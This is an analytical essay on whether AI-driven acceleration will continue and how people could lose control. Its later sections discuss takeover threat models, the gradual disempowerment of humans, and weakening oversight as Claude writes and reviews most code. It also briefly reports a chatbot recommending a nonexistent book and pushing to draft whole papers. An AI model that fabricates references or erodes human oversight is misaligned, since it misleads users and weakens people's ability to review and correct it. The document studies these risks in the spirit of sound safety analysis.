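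Together, these explanations account for most of the change in 2024 and some of the change in 2026. Researchers say AI helps them a great deal, so it would be surprising if it had contributed nothing to the 2026 change, but its contribution could be anywhere from modest to dominant. Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single measured increase in pace can't show whether the acceleration will compound. Epoch AI's index offers a way to test this without private data. If the pace since 2024 continues, the best score in November 2027 should be about 182. If progress instead runs at twice that pace from November 2026, when the trend value is 168, the best score should be about 196. Compounding acceleration would take it higher.

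## What could end the acceleration

Even if AI speeds up its own development, the acceleration must eventually end, because no physical quantity can grow without limit. Forecasters who expect a slowdown soon often assume that growth will follow an S-curve. Others point to particular shortages, such as electricity or money, or to parts of the economy that faster computers cannot speed up.

### Why an S-curve hides its ceiling

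If g stands for cK in the logistic equation, dA/dt = cA(K − A), the percentage growth rate is:

g(1 − A/K)

At 1 percent of the ceiling, K, the growth rate is only 1 percent below g. At half the ceiling, the growth rate is half of g and the amount added each year is at its largest.

The table compares an exponential that doubles every two years with two logistic curves that start at the same rate but have different ceilings.

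| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,800 | 970 | 31,700 |
| 40 | 1.05 million | 999 | 512,000 |

In year 10 the three curves differ by about 3 percent, which is less than the error in most historical records, so nobody could estimate the ceiling from the first decade. Modis and Kurzweil reached very different ceilings for computing by extrapolating from early data. *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (Lahoz-Beltra, 2014) recounts that Modis fitted an S-curve that levels off at 10^25 operations a second, while Kurzweil expected 10^50 or more.

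The height of the ceiling has little effect on when growth slows. A ceiling a thousand times higher delays the midpoint by only ten doublings, or 20 years in this example. If growth is hyperexponential before it slows, the delay is even shorter.

### One technology after another

A single logistic curve cannot explain past acceleration, because its percentage growth rate always falls. Kurzweil argues that each technology follows its own S-curve, and that a new technology takes over when the old one levels off, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Growth can then continue long after any one technology has stopped improving.

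Whether the total accelerates depends on when the replacements arrive. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. If one arrives every ten years, the total grows by about 26 percent a year on average, which is exponential growth with some fluctuations. If the intervals shrink by a fifth each time, to 8 years, then 6.4 and so on, infinitely many technologies arrive within 50 years and the total has a finite-time singularity. If the intervals lengthen, growth slows down even though each ceiling is still ten times as high as the last.

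A chain of S-curves therefore describes well how growth can outlast a technology, but it is a poor reason to expect growth to do so, because the formula doesn't ensure that anyone will invent the next technology in time. For example, when hard disk prices stopped falling in 2011, no cheaper successor was ready.

### A forecast that AI would peak in 2024

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied the chain to AI itself. Their main data were yearly counts of famous AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They added up three logistic curves, one for each wave of enthusiasm about AI:

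L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is the starting value, and each wave has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ and a width wᵢ. The first two waves had midpoints in 1957 and 1993 and ceilings of about 15 and 63 systems. The third wave, deep learning, had its midpoint in mid-2024 and a ceiling of 1,665 systems. Jin and colleagues concluded that AI was developing fastest around 2024 and that the wave would fade between 2035 and 2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. A separate fit to counts of AI preprints gave similar dates.

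The three-wave curve, which levels off, fitted far better than an exponential, but Jin and colleagues found that a log-periodic power law fitted almost equally well. In this kind of formula, which Johansen and Sornette used for world population, growth accelerates toward a singularity at a critical date. On the Akaike information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, the three waves scored 168.55 and the power law 168.88.

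The data also stop before the predicted midpoint, so the ceiling is extrapolated from the first half of the curve, which gives the least information about it. Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from universities, from companies and from collaborations between them. For 2023, those three curves add up to about 770 systems, almost exactly what the curve for the total gives. But the curve for the total has a ceiling of about 1,740, nearly 40 percent higher than the sum of the three separate ceilings, which is about 1,250.

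Events through 2026 are a weak test of the main forecast because the fitted curve adds about 96 famous systems a year at its peak and still adds 89 at the end of 2026, a drop too small to notice. The forecast for papers has done worse. It implies that AI preprints would peak at about 31,000 a year in late 2024, yet submissions to ICLR alone have since reached 60,000 for a single edition. Submissions are not preprints, and AI now helps write many of them, but the field's output doesn't appear to have peaked. Growth in Epoch AI's index of capabilities also didn't slow in the two years after September 2024.

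The forecast is based on a count of systems, which can level off while each system gets much better, so it does not predict capability. It is also hard to disprove, because if progress is still fast in 2040, one can add a fourth wave and keep the theory.

### Energy per operation

Some limits on growth cap the level a quantity can reach and others cap its growth rate, while many obstacles only delay when it reaches a given level.

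The best-known physical limit on computing is Landauer's principle. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Logic gates in today's best chips use about 100,000 times as much, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026).

Ordinary chips, which use a technology called CMOS, can't close most of that gap. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a central estimate for their maximum efficiency of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times better than chips in 2023. Storing a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum, and even multiplying two 4-bit numbers requires between 30 and 3,000 transistors to switch. Charging the wires between transistors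 probably uses more energy than the switching, and the wires have hardly become more efficient in a decade or two.

A 200-fold gain is between seven and eight doublings. Efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, so at that pace chips would reach the maximum in the mid-2040s. The estimate is rough, since the range for transistor switching alone spans a factor of more than 3,000, but a ceiling ten times higher would delay that date by only nine years.

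Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, was less concerned about energy. He calculated that the energy needed for a computation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s, and argued that in theory such savings could keep pace with growing output. This argument is much weaker for chips of the present kind, because their energy efficiency can improve only by a further factor of 200.

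Engineers could get around the Landauer limit with reversible computing, in which the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs, so the machine doesn't have to erase anything. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) notes that such computations have no known fundamental minimum energy, though they would require very different circuits. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that reaching Landauer's limit requires a system to stay in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy than the limit. For a given technology, then, physics caps computing per joule, but it caps total computing only if the supply of energy is also limited.

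### Electricity, factories and money

Lahoz-Beltra estimated that, without better technology, the internet would need all the world's electricity by 2062. He assumed that it used 2 percent of that electricity, the output of 30 nuclear power stations, and that stored information doubled every two years. That date doesn't follow from his assumptions, because it fits demand that grows by a constant 30 power stations a year. If demand had doubled every two years, the internet would have needed all the world's electricity by about 2025. This didn't happen, mainly because each unit of computing came to need far less energy.

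AI computing is growing too fast for gains in energy efficiency to offset its rising electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If computing power keeps tripling each year and efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, electricity use grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if AI started at 1 percent of the world's electricity, it would need all of it in five and a half years.

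Long before that, electricity would start to limit the growth rate. If the power available to AI grew by 5 percent a year and efficiency kept improving at its present pace, computing could grow by about 36 percent a year, doubling every 2.3 years instead of every seven or eight months. Once chips reached their maximum efficiency, computing could grow by only 5 percent a year. So far the strain hardly appears in national statistics. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) showed US electricity generation growing only slightly faster than its historical average.

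Chip factories also limit the growth rate. A factory for the most advanced chips costs $20 billion or more, and according to Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a new factory doubles about every four years. If investment doubles at the same rate, manufacturers can build only as many new factories as before. Better chips can still increase computing output, but the number of factories no longer adds to its growth. The years it takes to build each factory mostly delay growth rather than lower its rate.

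Training costs could outgrow the money available, though money has been plentiful. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported that month in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. If training costs rose as fast as chip use did in the late 2010s, the cost of a training run would grow from $1 billion to more than this total within four years.

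In the long run, capital limits the growth rate, because spending on AI can grow faster than the economy only until it makes up a large share of the economy. The limit would rise if AI made the whole economy grow faster. The economists Wachter and Wachter estimated in 2026 that current investment in AI implies a total of between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra economic growth by 2030. That range covers both a modest boost and an upheaval, so current investment is a poor guide to where the limit lies.

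### Data and experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four things that could hold back AI research even if AI did most of the thinking: human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for training, and data.

People write a limited amount, which caps the level that a model can reach by imitating their writing. Jin and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the number of internet users, who supply much of the text and images for training, and expected it to level off after 2035. If developers tripled the amount of data they used every year, doubling the world's supply would delay a shortage by less than eight months. A shortage would matter less for programming and mathematics, where models can practise on problems that a computer checks, and probably more for work that needs human judgment.

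Experiments are a harder limit to avoid. If a year-long research project includes a month of waiting for an experiment that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only 12 times as fast. Such waits cap the growth rate, as the minimum generation time does, unless researchers learn more from each experiment or do without it.

More computing power shortens some experiments, so whether the acceleration continues depends heavily on whether researchers can replace large experiments with thought. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily computing power and researchers' work substitute for each other. The result depends heavily on how one models research, especially on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and four companies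 are a small sample for settling the question.

Tasks that only people can do are also a bottleneck. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), if AI takes over these tasks too slowly, they make up a growing share of the cost of research and eventually determine how fast research proceeds.

### Slow sectors in a fast economy

Nordhaus applied this reasoning to the whole economy. People can't eat the output of a computer, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how readily people replace other things with information as information gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If information becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to other goods, people increase their relative use of it by σ percent.

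When σ is above 1, people buy so much more of the cheaper good that its share of spending rises, and when σ is below 1, its share falls. If productivity grows at the rate h₁ in information and h₂ elsewhere, the ratio of spending on information to spending on everything else changes at the rate (σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂).

In an economy that spends half its income on information, where productivity grows by 10 percent a year in information and not at all elsewhere, consumption initially grows by 5 percent a year. After 50 years with a σ of 1.25, information takes up 78 percent of spending, and growth has risen to 7.8 percent. With a σ of 0.5, its share has dropped to under 8 percent and growth to less than 0.8 percent over the same period, even though technology has improved just as fast.

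Production can accelerate much more than this, because machines also help make more machines. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed amount of labour, capital that improved by 10 percent a year, and a σ of 1.25. Growth eventually increased without limit, but took about 70 years to become very fast. With a σ below 1, output per person stopped growing.

He then derived seven tests for whether the United States was approaching an economic singularity, which he defined as growth of more than 20 percent a year. The last column gives the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's ratings for the closest matching indicators.

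| Test | Result in 2015 | Rating in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts toward goods with fast productivity growth | Failed | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth rises | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but a century away | Strong evidence |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | Failed | Not tracked |
| Capital grows rapidly relative to output | Failed | Not tracked |
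| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Passed, but over a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Wage growth rises | Failed | Not tracked |

The failures were fairly clear. Americans tended to spend a smaller share of their income on goods that became relatively cheaper, although there was weak evidence of the opposite from 1990 to 2013. Productivity growth had not risen, and wages grew more slowly after 2000 than in the 1990s.

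The two tests that the hypothesis passed are weaker evidence than they seem. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000, but part of that may reflect housing or measurement errors. Nordhaus's simulated economy took off when the share passed 80 percent, which would happen around 2100 if the trend stayed steady. But the hypothesis he was testing predicts an accelerating trend, so that date is a poor guide to when a singularity would occur. One contributor to *Are we approaching the singularity*, an online discussion of the paper, accepted the tests as evidence against a singularity happening soon but doubted the model's assumption that ordinary physical capital would keep growing slowly.

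Newer data show the same pattern. Of the 12 indicators that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracked in July 2026, two gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. But the method compares recent values with a trend held flat from 2010, so an indicator can be rated "strong" just for continuing an old upward trend, as both of these were. Output and productivity, where a singularity would ultimately have to appear, grew at ordinary rates.

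The statistics could be missing part of the change. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, point out that businesses increasingly rent AI through cloud services, which national accounts often treat as a running cost instead of an investment. Official price indexes also miss much of the improvement in quality. Both problems can hide the spread of AI, but the study's estimates still suggest that other parts of the economy are holding back AI's effect.

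*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) uses software to illustrate such a bottleneck. Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer if everything else stayed the same. But other things might change, since software can also help people invent things and automate other work. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) includes those effects in a model where every task is essential and tasks substitute poorly for one another. In this model, if automation continues as it has in the past, growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last slow tasks.

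Slow sectors cap the economy's growth rate for as long as they stay slow. If machines eventually do the work in those sectors too, the bottlenecks only delay the acceleration. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because no past technology could do nearly every task. The Open Philanthropy report on growth found that explosive growth (more than 30 percent a year) was plausible by 2100 but far from certain, which seems a fair reading of the economics.

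### Walsh's six objections

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) raises six objections to the prediction of runaway growth in machine intelligence, though Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) replies to each objection.

Walsh's best-known objection is that thinking faster isn't the same as being more intelligent, since a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. Yampolskiy answered that nobody has tried giving a dog thousands of years of training, which is true but a weak argument. A better answer is that the feedback loop only needs machines to do more research, not to become more intelligent, so the comparison with a dog, which can't do research at all, doesn't apply.

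Walsh also asked why human intelligence should be a tipping point, when it is just one place on a spectrum that starts with cockroaches. Yampolskiy appealed to the Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute anything a computer can. But the cheapest computer with unlimited memory can do that too, so the thesis gives no reason to treat human intelligence as a tipping point. The threshold that matters is the ability to do AI research, and people happen to have been doing that research.

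Yampolskiy considered the strongest objection to be that being good at a task differs from being good at improving oneself. In 2016 Walsh could fairly say that deep learning had become much better at recognizing speech without improving deep learning itself. The objection is much weaker now because AI systems do part of the research that improves AI.

Walsh noted that with diminishing returns, a machine could improve itself forever and still improve only a little overall. If each gain is half the size of the last, the total never exceeds twice the first gain. Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can also add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. Both are right about the mathematics, but Yampolskiy's series grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 improvements to reach ten times the first gain. It produces rapid growth only if the improvements also come faster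 and faster.

Walsh's remaining objections are that physical laws or the complexity of intelligence itself may limit what machines can achieve. Yampolskiy replied that any such limit may be too far away to matter. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) similarly cites an argument that machines might think up to a million times faster than people. A distant limit is plausible for intelligence, which nobody knows how to measure against a maximum, but less so for energy use, where present chips may be within a factor of 200 of their limit.

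Some problems also get harder faster than computers improve. If the work doubles with each item added to a problem, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more items, and no computer can solve an undecidable problem. Yampolskiy answered that a machine needn't solve such problems to be far more capable than people, and Walsh himself acknowledged that AI often gets by with approximate methods. These limits restrict what machines can achieve on particular problems, but don't determine how quickly they improve at others.

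## Human decision-making when machines process most information

Limits on energy and money, along with slow experiments, may eventually hold AI back, but people could lose control of events well before that. Control here means being able to understand a change, choose whether to accept it, and reverse it if it goes badly. All of this takes time, so fast change makes it harder. Even if change doesn't accelerate, people could lose control by gradually handing decisions to machines that make them more cheaply.

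### Fixed delays and shrinking doubling times

Many public decisions follow a timetable that faster computers don't shorten. The United States has elected a president every four years since the eighteenth century. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 Anthropic essay on AI that does AI research, points out that greater intelligence can't bring an election forward when a constitution fixes the date. Courts also need time to hear both sides, and a treaty has to wait until the most reluctant government agrees.

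There is little evidence on whether institutions have become faster or slower over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in 2020 held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The case also shows that institutions can hurry, since the FDA authorized the vaccine three weeks after Pfizer applied, and an ordinary review takes many months.

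If a decision takes time D, a quantity with doubling time T grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) in the meantime, so the same delay matters more when the doubling time is shorter. The table compares the two-year doubling of Moore's law with the doubling times that Anthropic gives for AI's time horizon, which are seven months in earlier years and four months more recently.

| Delay | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
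|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 1.01-fold | 1.05-fold | 1.09-fold |
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 4 years | 4-fold | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

An institution can therefore fall behind without slowing down, because the doubling time shrinks. The growth factors overstate the problem, since a law doesn't become a hundred times less suitable when AI's time horizon grows a hundredfold. Still, in two years, the length of one US House term, the time horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from about four minutes to twelve hours.

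### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology could soon advance as much in ten years as it did between 1925 and 2025. They start from AI research effort, the total research-related thinking that all AI systems do. The computation used to train leading models grows 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make training about three times as efficient each year, for a combined gain of more than tenfold. Developers can use such gains to run a model of the same ability with less computation, so each chip can support roughly ten times as many AI researchers as a year earlier. The computing power available to run models also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so total AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year.

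Human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster, which they get by dividing its yearly increase of 2,400 percent by 4 percent. AI research effort doubles every 2.6 months and human research effort about every 18 years, a ratio of roughly 80. AI adds little to the total while it does only a small share of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to match human research effort within two decades, and quite possibly within one. After that, the total grows almost as fast as AI's own contribution.

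The growth equation from Charles Jones's model converts research effort into technological progress. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 for the economy as a whole, a 4 percent annual rise in research effort improves technology by 1.25 percent a year, so a century at that pace makes the economy about 3.5 times as productive. To achieve the same gain in a decade, research effort has to double every year, growing about 1,000-fold over the decade.

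In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and AI does not set off a feedback loop in software. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year after it matches human research effort, or ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

The conclusion can therefore hold even if the growth figures are far off. It depends more on how much extra thinking can achieve without extra laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this with a formula that gives thinking a weight of 70 percent and physical labour and equipment 30 percent. If the physical inputs don't grow, thinking has to increase by a further factor of 3.7 at the start and then grow 43 percent faster. But the formula sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, which means enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. If the elasticity were below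 1, a shortage of laboratories would limit the pace of progress, however much thinking was added.

Their treatment of researchers who work in parallel has a similar weakness. They also consider a version, which they credit to Trammell, in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then makes progress about 13 times as fast, not much above the tenfold they need. This version also leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They accept that the outcome is then no longer clear.

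MacAskill and Moorhouse still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials took as long as they do now. In that case, regulators of software would have trouble keeping up much sooner than regulators of medicines.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" points out that if everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. The danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up, and human thought is the main example. The paper compares the situation to living through the last century's changes while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It also imagines the Cuban missile crisis running ten times as fast, which would cut its thirteen days to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that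 a decision within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier. New weapons and new kinds of cyberattack could arrive more often as technology speeds up, though crises themselves would not necessarily unfold faster.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In the slower process that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe, people lose influence even though AI improves step by step and no machine ever seizes power. Their argument has six steps:

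1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI pursues those rewards more effectively.
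5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to others, for example when companies use their wealth to shape the law.
6. People eventually become unable to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends most on the second step. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, and one that needs soldiers has to worry about whether they will obey. A government that could tax data centres and send out drones instead would have less reason to do either. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because most no longer work but still do well out of democratic politics. Voting can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live in countries where other people still do the work and staff the government, so their case can't show whether votes would be enough to protect people if hardly anyone did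 either.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who dislike what a technology is doing to them can organize against it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds under European labour protections, Chinese state control and lighter American regulation.

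Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

Leaving out resistance is a flaw, but these examples don't show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts from people. A strike costs an employer much less if machines can do the strikers' work. So resistance probably works best while companies and governments still depend on people. Differences between countries may not last either. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if even one country allowed the fastest possible industrial growth, it would soon have most of the world's industry.

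### Developers who act for the machine

In *Instrumental succession*, Estep (2026) looks for the loss of control inside the companies that build AI. Estep observes that current language models have no fixed goal of their own and take on whatever goal each user brings. In older theories of AI takeover, Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom supposed that a machine with a fixed goal would protect itself, improve itself and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal.

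Their developers, however, do all these things for them. They guard the AIs against attack and shutdown, stop rivals from copying them, make them more capable and efficient, and raise money for chips and electricity. They do so for ordinary commercial reasons, without intending to give the AIs any power.

At first, people decide how to train the AI, which values to give it, what resources it may use, and when to change it or switch it off. As the AI improves, it takes on a growing share of these decisions, and people move from doing the work to reviewing it and then to general supervision. Estep compares this to a car with two sets of controls, in which the computer learns from the human driver until the steering wheel no longer does anything. When the AI's work becomes too difficult for people to review, their supervision has little effect. Estep proposes that people merge with AI, but one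 can accept this account of the problem without accepting the proposed solution.

Much of this account applies to any valuable asset. Owners protect, finance and improve oil refineries and racehorses without ceding any authority to them. The thesis therefore depends on whether developers are handing over decisions to machines.

### Writing code and making decisions

Estep's evidence comes from Anthropic, whose AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its software as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. That is a large increase, but writing code is different from deciding what to build. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, have written nearly all machine code for decades, while people have continued to decide what software companies build.

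Claude has more freedom than a compiler because Anthropic's engineers can give it a loosely described problem and let it find a method, which involves many small design decisions. People still set the goals, and Anthropic reports that Claude remains much weaker at choosing them. In one project, AI agents working on a safety problem closed 97 percent of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one, while two human researchers closed 23 percent. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

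Anthropic has tried to measure judgement more directly. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn, and asked several Claude models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred those from the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, it would still prefer the researchers' choices more often overall.

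Code review is better evidence for Estep's view, because accepting or rejecting a change is a decision. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. By spring 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. At that rate, an engineer who spends twice as long on review as before can give each line only a quarter as much attention. Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck, so people evidently still do a good deal of it.

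Staff also correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year earlier. Claude's work may have improved, or people may be checking it less carefully, and the falling rate of corrections doesn't show which. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

People at this one company have handed Claude most of the work of writing code and some of the checking, but few of the decisions about goals. The managers could still order everyone to write code by hand again, but that would become more expensive with each month of reliance on Claude. They could therefore keep the authority to reverse the change long after reversing it had stopped being practical.

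### Speed limits and faster oversight

Handing over work can also give people more control over their lives. A patient who relies on a surgeon has more options than one without a surgeon. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without Claude probably nobody would have done the work. Delegating work like this gives people more choices as long as they can judge the result and take the task back.

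Slow institutions can protect people as well as hinder them. The mismatch in speed between machines and institutions is most dangerous where the law lets companies act first. In most countries, a company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it. If AI designed drugs a hundred times as fast, applications would pile up, but new drugs would still reach patients at the regulator's pace. Most software needs no approval before release, so courts and legislatures deal with it only after it has spread.

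Governments could extend this kind of speed limit to AI development. Anthropic believes the world should have the option to slow or pause work on the most advanced AI, and expects it would join a pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who cheated could take the lead. Earlier arms control systems took decades to build.

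Another answer is to speed up institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose faster democratic processes, AI delegates that would act for individual people, and rules for human oversight. MacAskill and Moorhouse want AI tools for negotiation and policy advice to be widely used before progress accelerates. Nobody has yet tested such proposals at close to the speeds in question, but simple arithmetic can give a rough idea of what they could achieve.

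Suppose a review takes ten months, with eight spent on reading and analysis and two on hearings, notice periods and votes. If AI makes the analysis ten times as fast, the review takes 2.8 months. If technology also advances ten times as fast, it would change as much during the review as it now does in 28 months. Without AI's help, the 28 months would be 100, but the review would still fall further behind than it does today. AI delegates have another weakness, because a person who can't follow a decision may also be unable to tell whether the delegate acted in their interest.

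People have to make some decisions before better tools exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power have to come before an intelligence explosion, and it is easier to agree while nobody knows who will end up with the power. Early choices can also last a long time. In 1846 Parliament settled a dispute between British railway companies by fixing the distance between the rails, and most British trains still run on track of that width.

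### Societies as information processors

Machines that make decisions are the latest of many changes in how societies handle information. *An Outline of Human Socioenvironmental Coevolution*, by the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw (2019), traces these changes through all of human history, starting with hunter-gatherers. *The evolution of knowledge processing and the sustainability conundrum* (Grumbach and van der Leeuw, 2021) describes the feedback loop behind them. By solving problems, people learn to notice more features of the world and so can take on more complicated problems. Some of these are too much for one person, so larger groups form to deal with them. The loop resembles Kremer's link between population and invention, except that society also has to reorganize itself to use what it has learned.

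In *Modeling the Dynamics of Socioenvironmental Transitions* (2019), van der Leeuw describes how villages gave way to urban societies. Slow environmental changes dominated at first, but by the end faster social changes controlled the whole system. Faster machines might come to dominate slower human institutions in a similar way, though the analogy is weak evidence for this.

Processing more information doesn't necessarily help people act on it. Grumbach and van der Leeuw argue that the ability to use knowledge has lagged behind the ability to produce it. One reason is that people notice only a limited number of the world's features, while their actions affect many more. For example, the engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State did not foresee that a moderate wind could make the deck swing more and more violently, and the bridge collapsed a few months after it opened in 1940.

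Institutions sometimes fail to act even when they have enough time. The physicist Edward Teller warned the American oil industry about the risks to the climate in 1959, early enough for even very slow institutions to respond. Conflicting interests probably explain that failure better than slow decision-making does, and faster machines would not remove those conflicts.

Van der Leeuw's framework is too broad to yield predictions, because almost any social change involves information. It is more useful for comparing AI with earlier technologies. Writing and printing let people store and copy information, and the telegraph let them send it quickly, but someone still had to read the message and decide what to do. Computers can interpret information and act on it without a human reader, which weakens the dependence on people that Kulveit and colleagues consider so important. Grumbach and van der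 Leeuw suggest that societies might eventually rely on autonomous machines to stay within environmental limits, with extensive control over how people live. They don't estimate how likely this is.

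## Merging humans with machines

Some writers think people could keep their influence over fast machines by merging with them. In a human-machine merger, human and machine information processing work as one system for a lasting period. This definition could cover anything from relying on a phone all day to copying a brain into a computer, so one author says the merger has already happened while another expects it in 2045. The boldest promises concern forms of merger that nobody has built, and even in those it is unclear how much the human part would decide.

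### From phones to copied brains

Hilbert, who helped measure the world's stored information, believes people already depend on machines so much that the two have merged. In the UC Davis profile, he suggests that anyone who doubts this should turn off their phone for a year, or try to live without any direct or indirect contact with digital payments. They might survive, he says, but would no longer be an integral part of modern society. Hilbert and two biologists compare this merger to evolutionary transitions in which separate life forms combined into a new organism.

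The phone test shows that people can't easily do without their phones, but dependence alone isn't a merger, since most people would manage for even less time without water pipes. Computers differ from pipes because they take over some of the thinking. *Being Human in the Age of AI* (Poerwandari, 2026) describes how an Indonesian psychologist opened ChatGPT repeatedly through the working day and came to treat it as a discussion partner. The conversations prompted new research ideas faster than Poerwandari could develop them. The chatbot also kept offering to draft whole papers, and once recommended a nonexistent book attributed to Poerwandari. Poerwandari still reads every reference and takes responsibility for every word, so in this case the person remains in charge.

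Estep also considers the merger under way, but for a different reason. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from an enormous body of human writing, full of human values and habits. Estep compares this to a genome, which gives an animal instincts it never had to learn. This fairly describes where the models come from, but a common origin is not a lasting connection, since a model can keep running after everyone whose writing it learned from has died. Estep expects closer hybrids in future, which might represent one person or a group and need not look human.

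A brain-computer interface physically connects a brain to a computer. Electrodes record the activity of brain cells or stimulate them, and software translates between the brain and the computer. Surgeons already implant stimulating electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease and some kinds of deafness. The most radical proposals are to replace the brain piece by piece with electronics, or to scan it and run a copy on a computer, called uploading.

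### Kurzweil's and Estep's reasons for merging

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) divides history into six epochs according to what carries information. In the first four, the carriers are, in order, atoms, DNA, brains and technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with technology, and in the sixth, the combined intelligence spreads through the universe.

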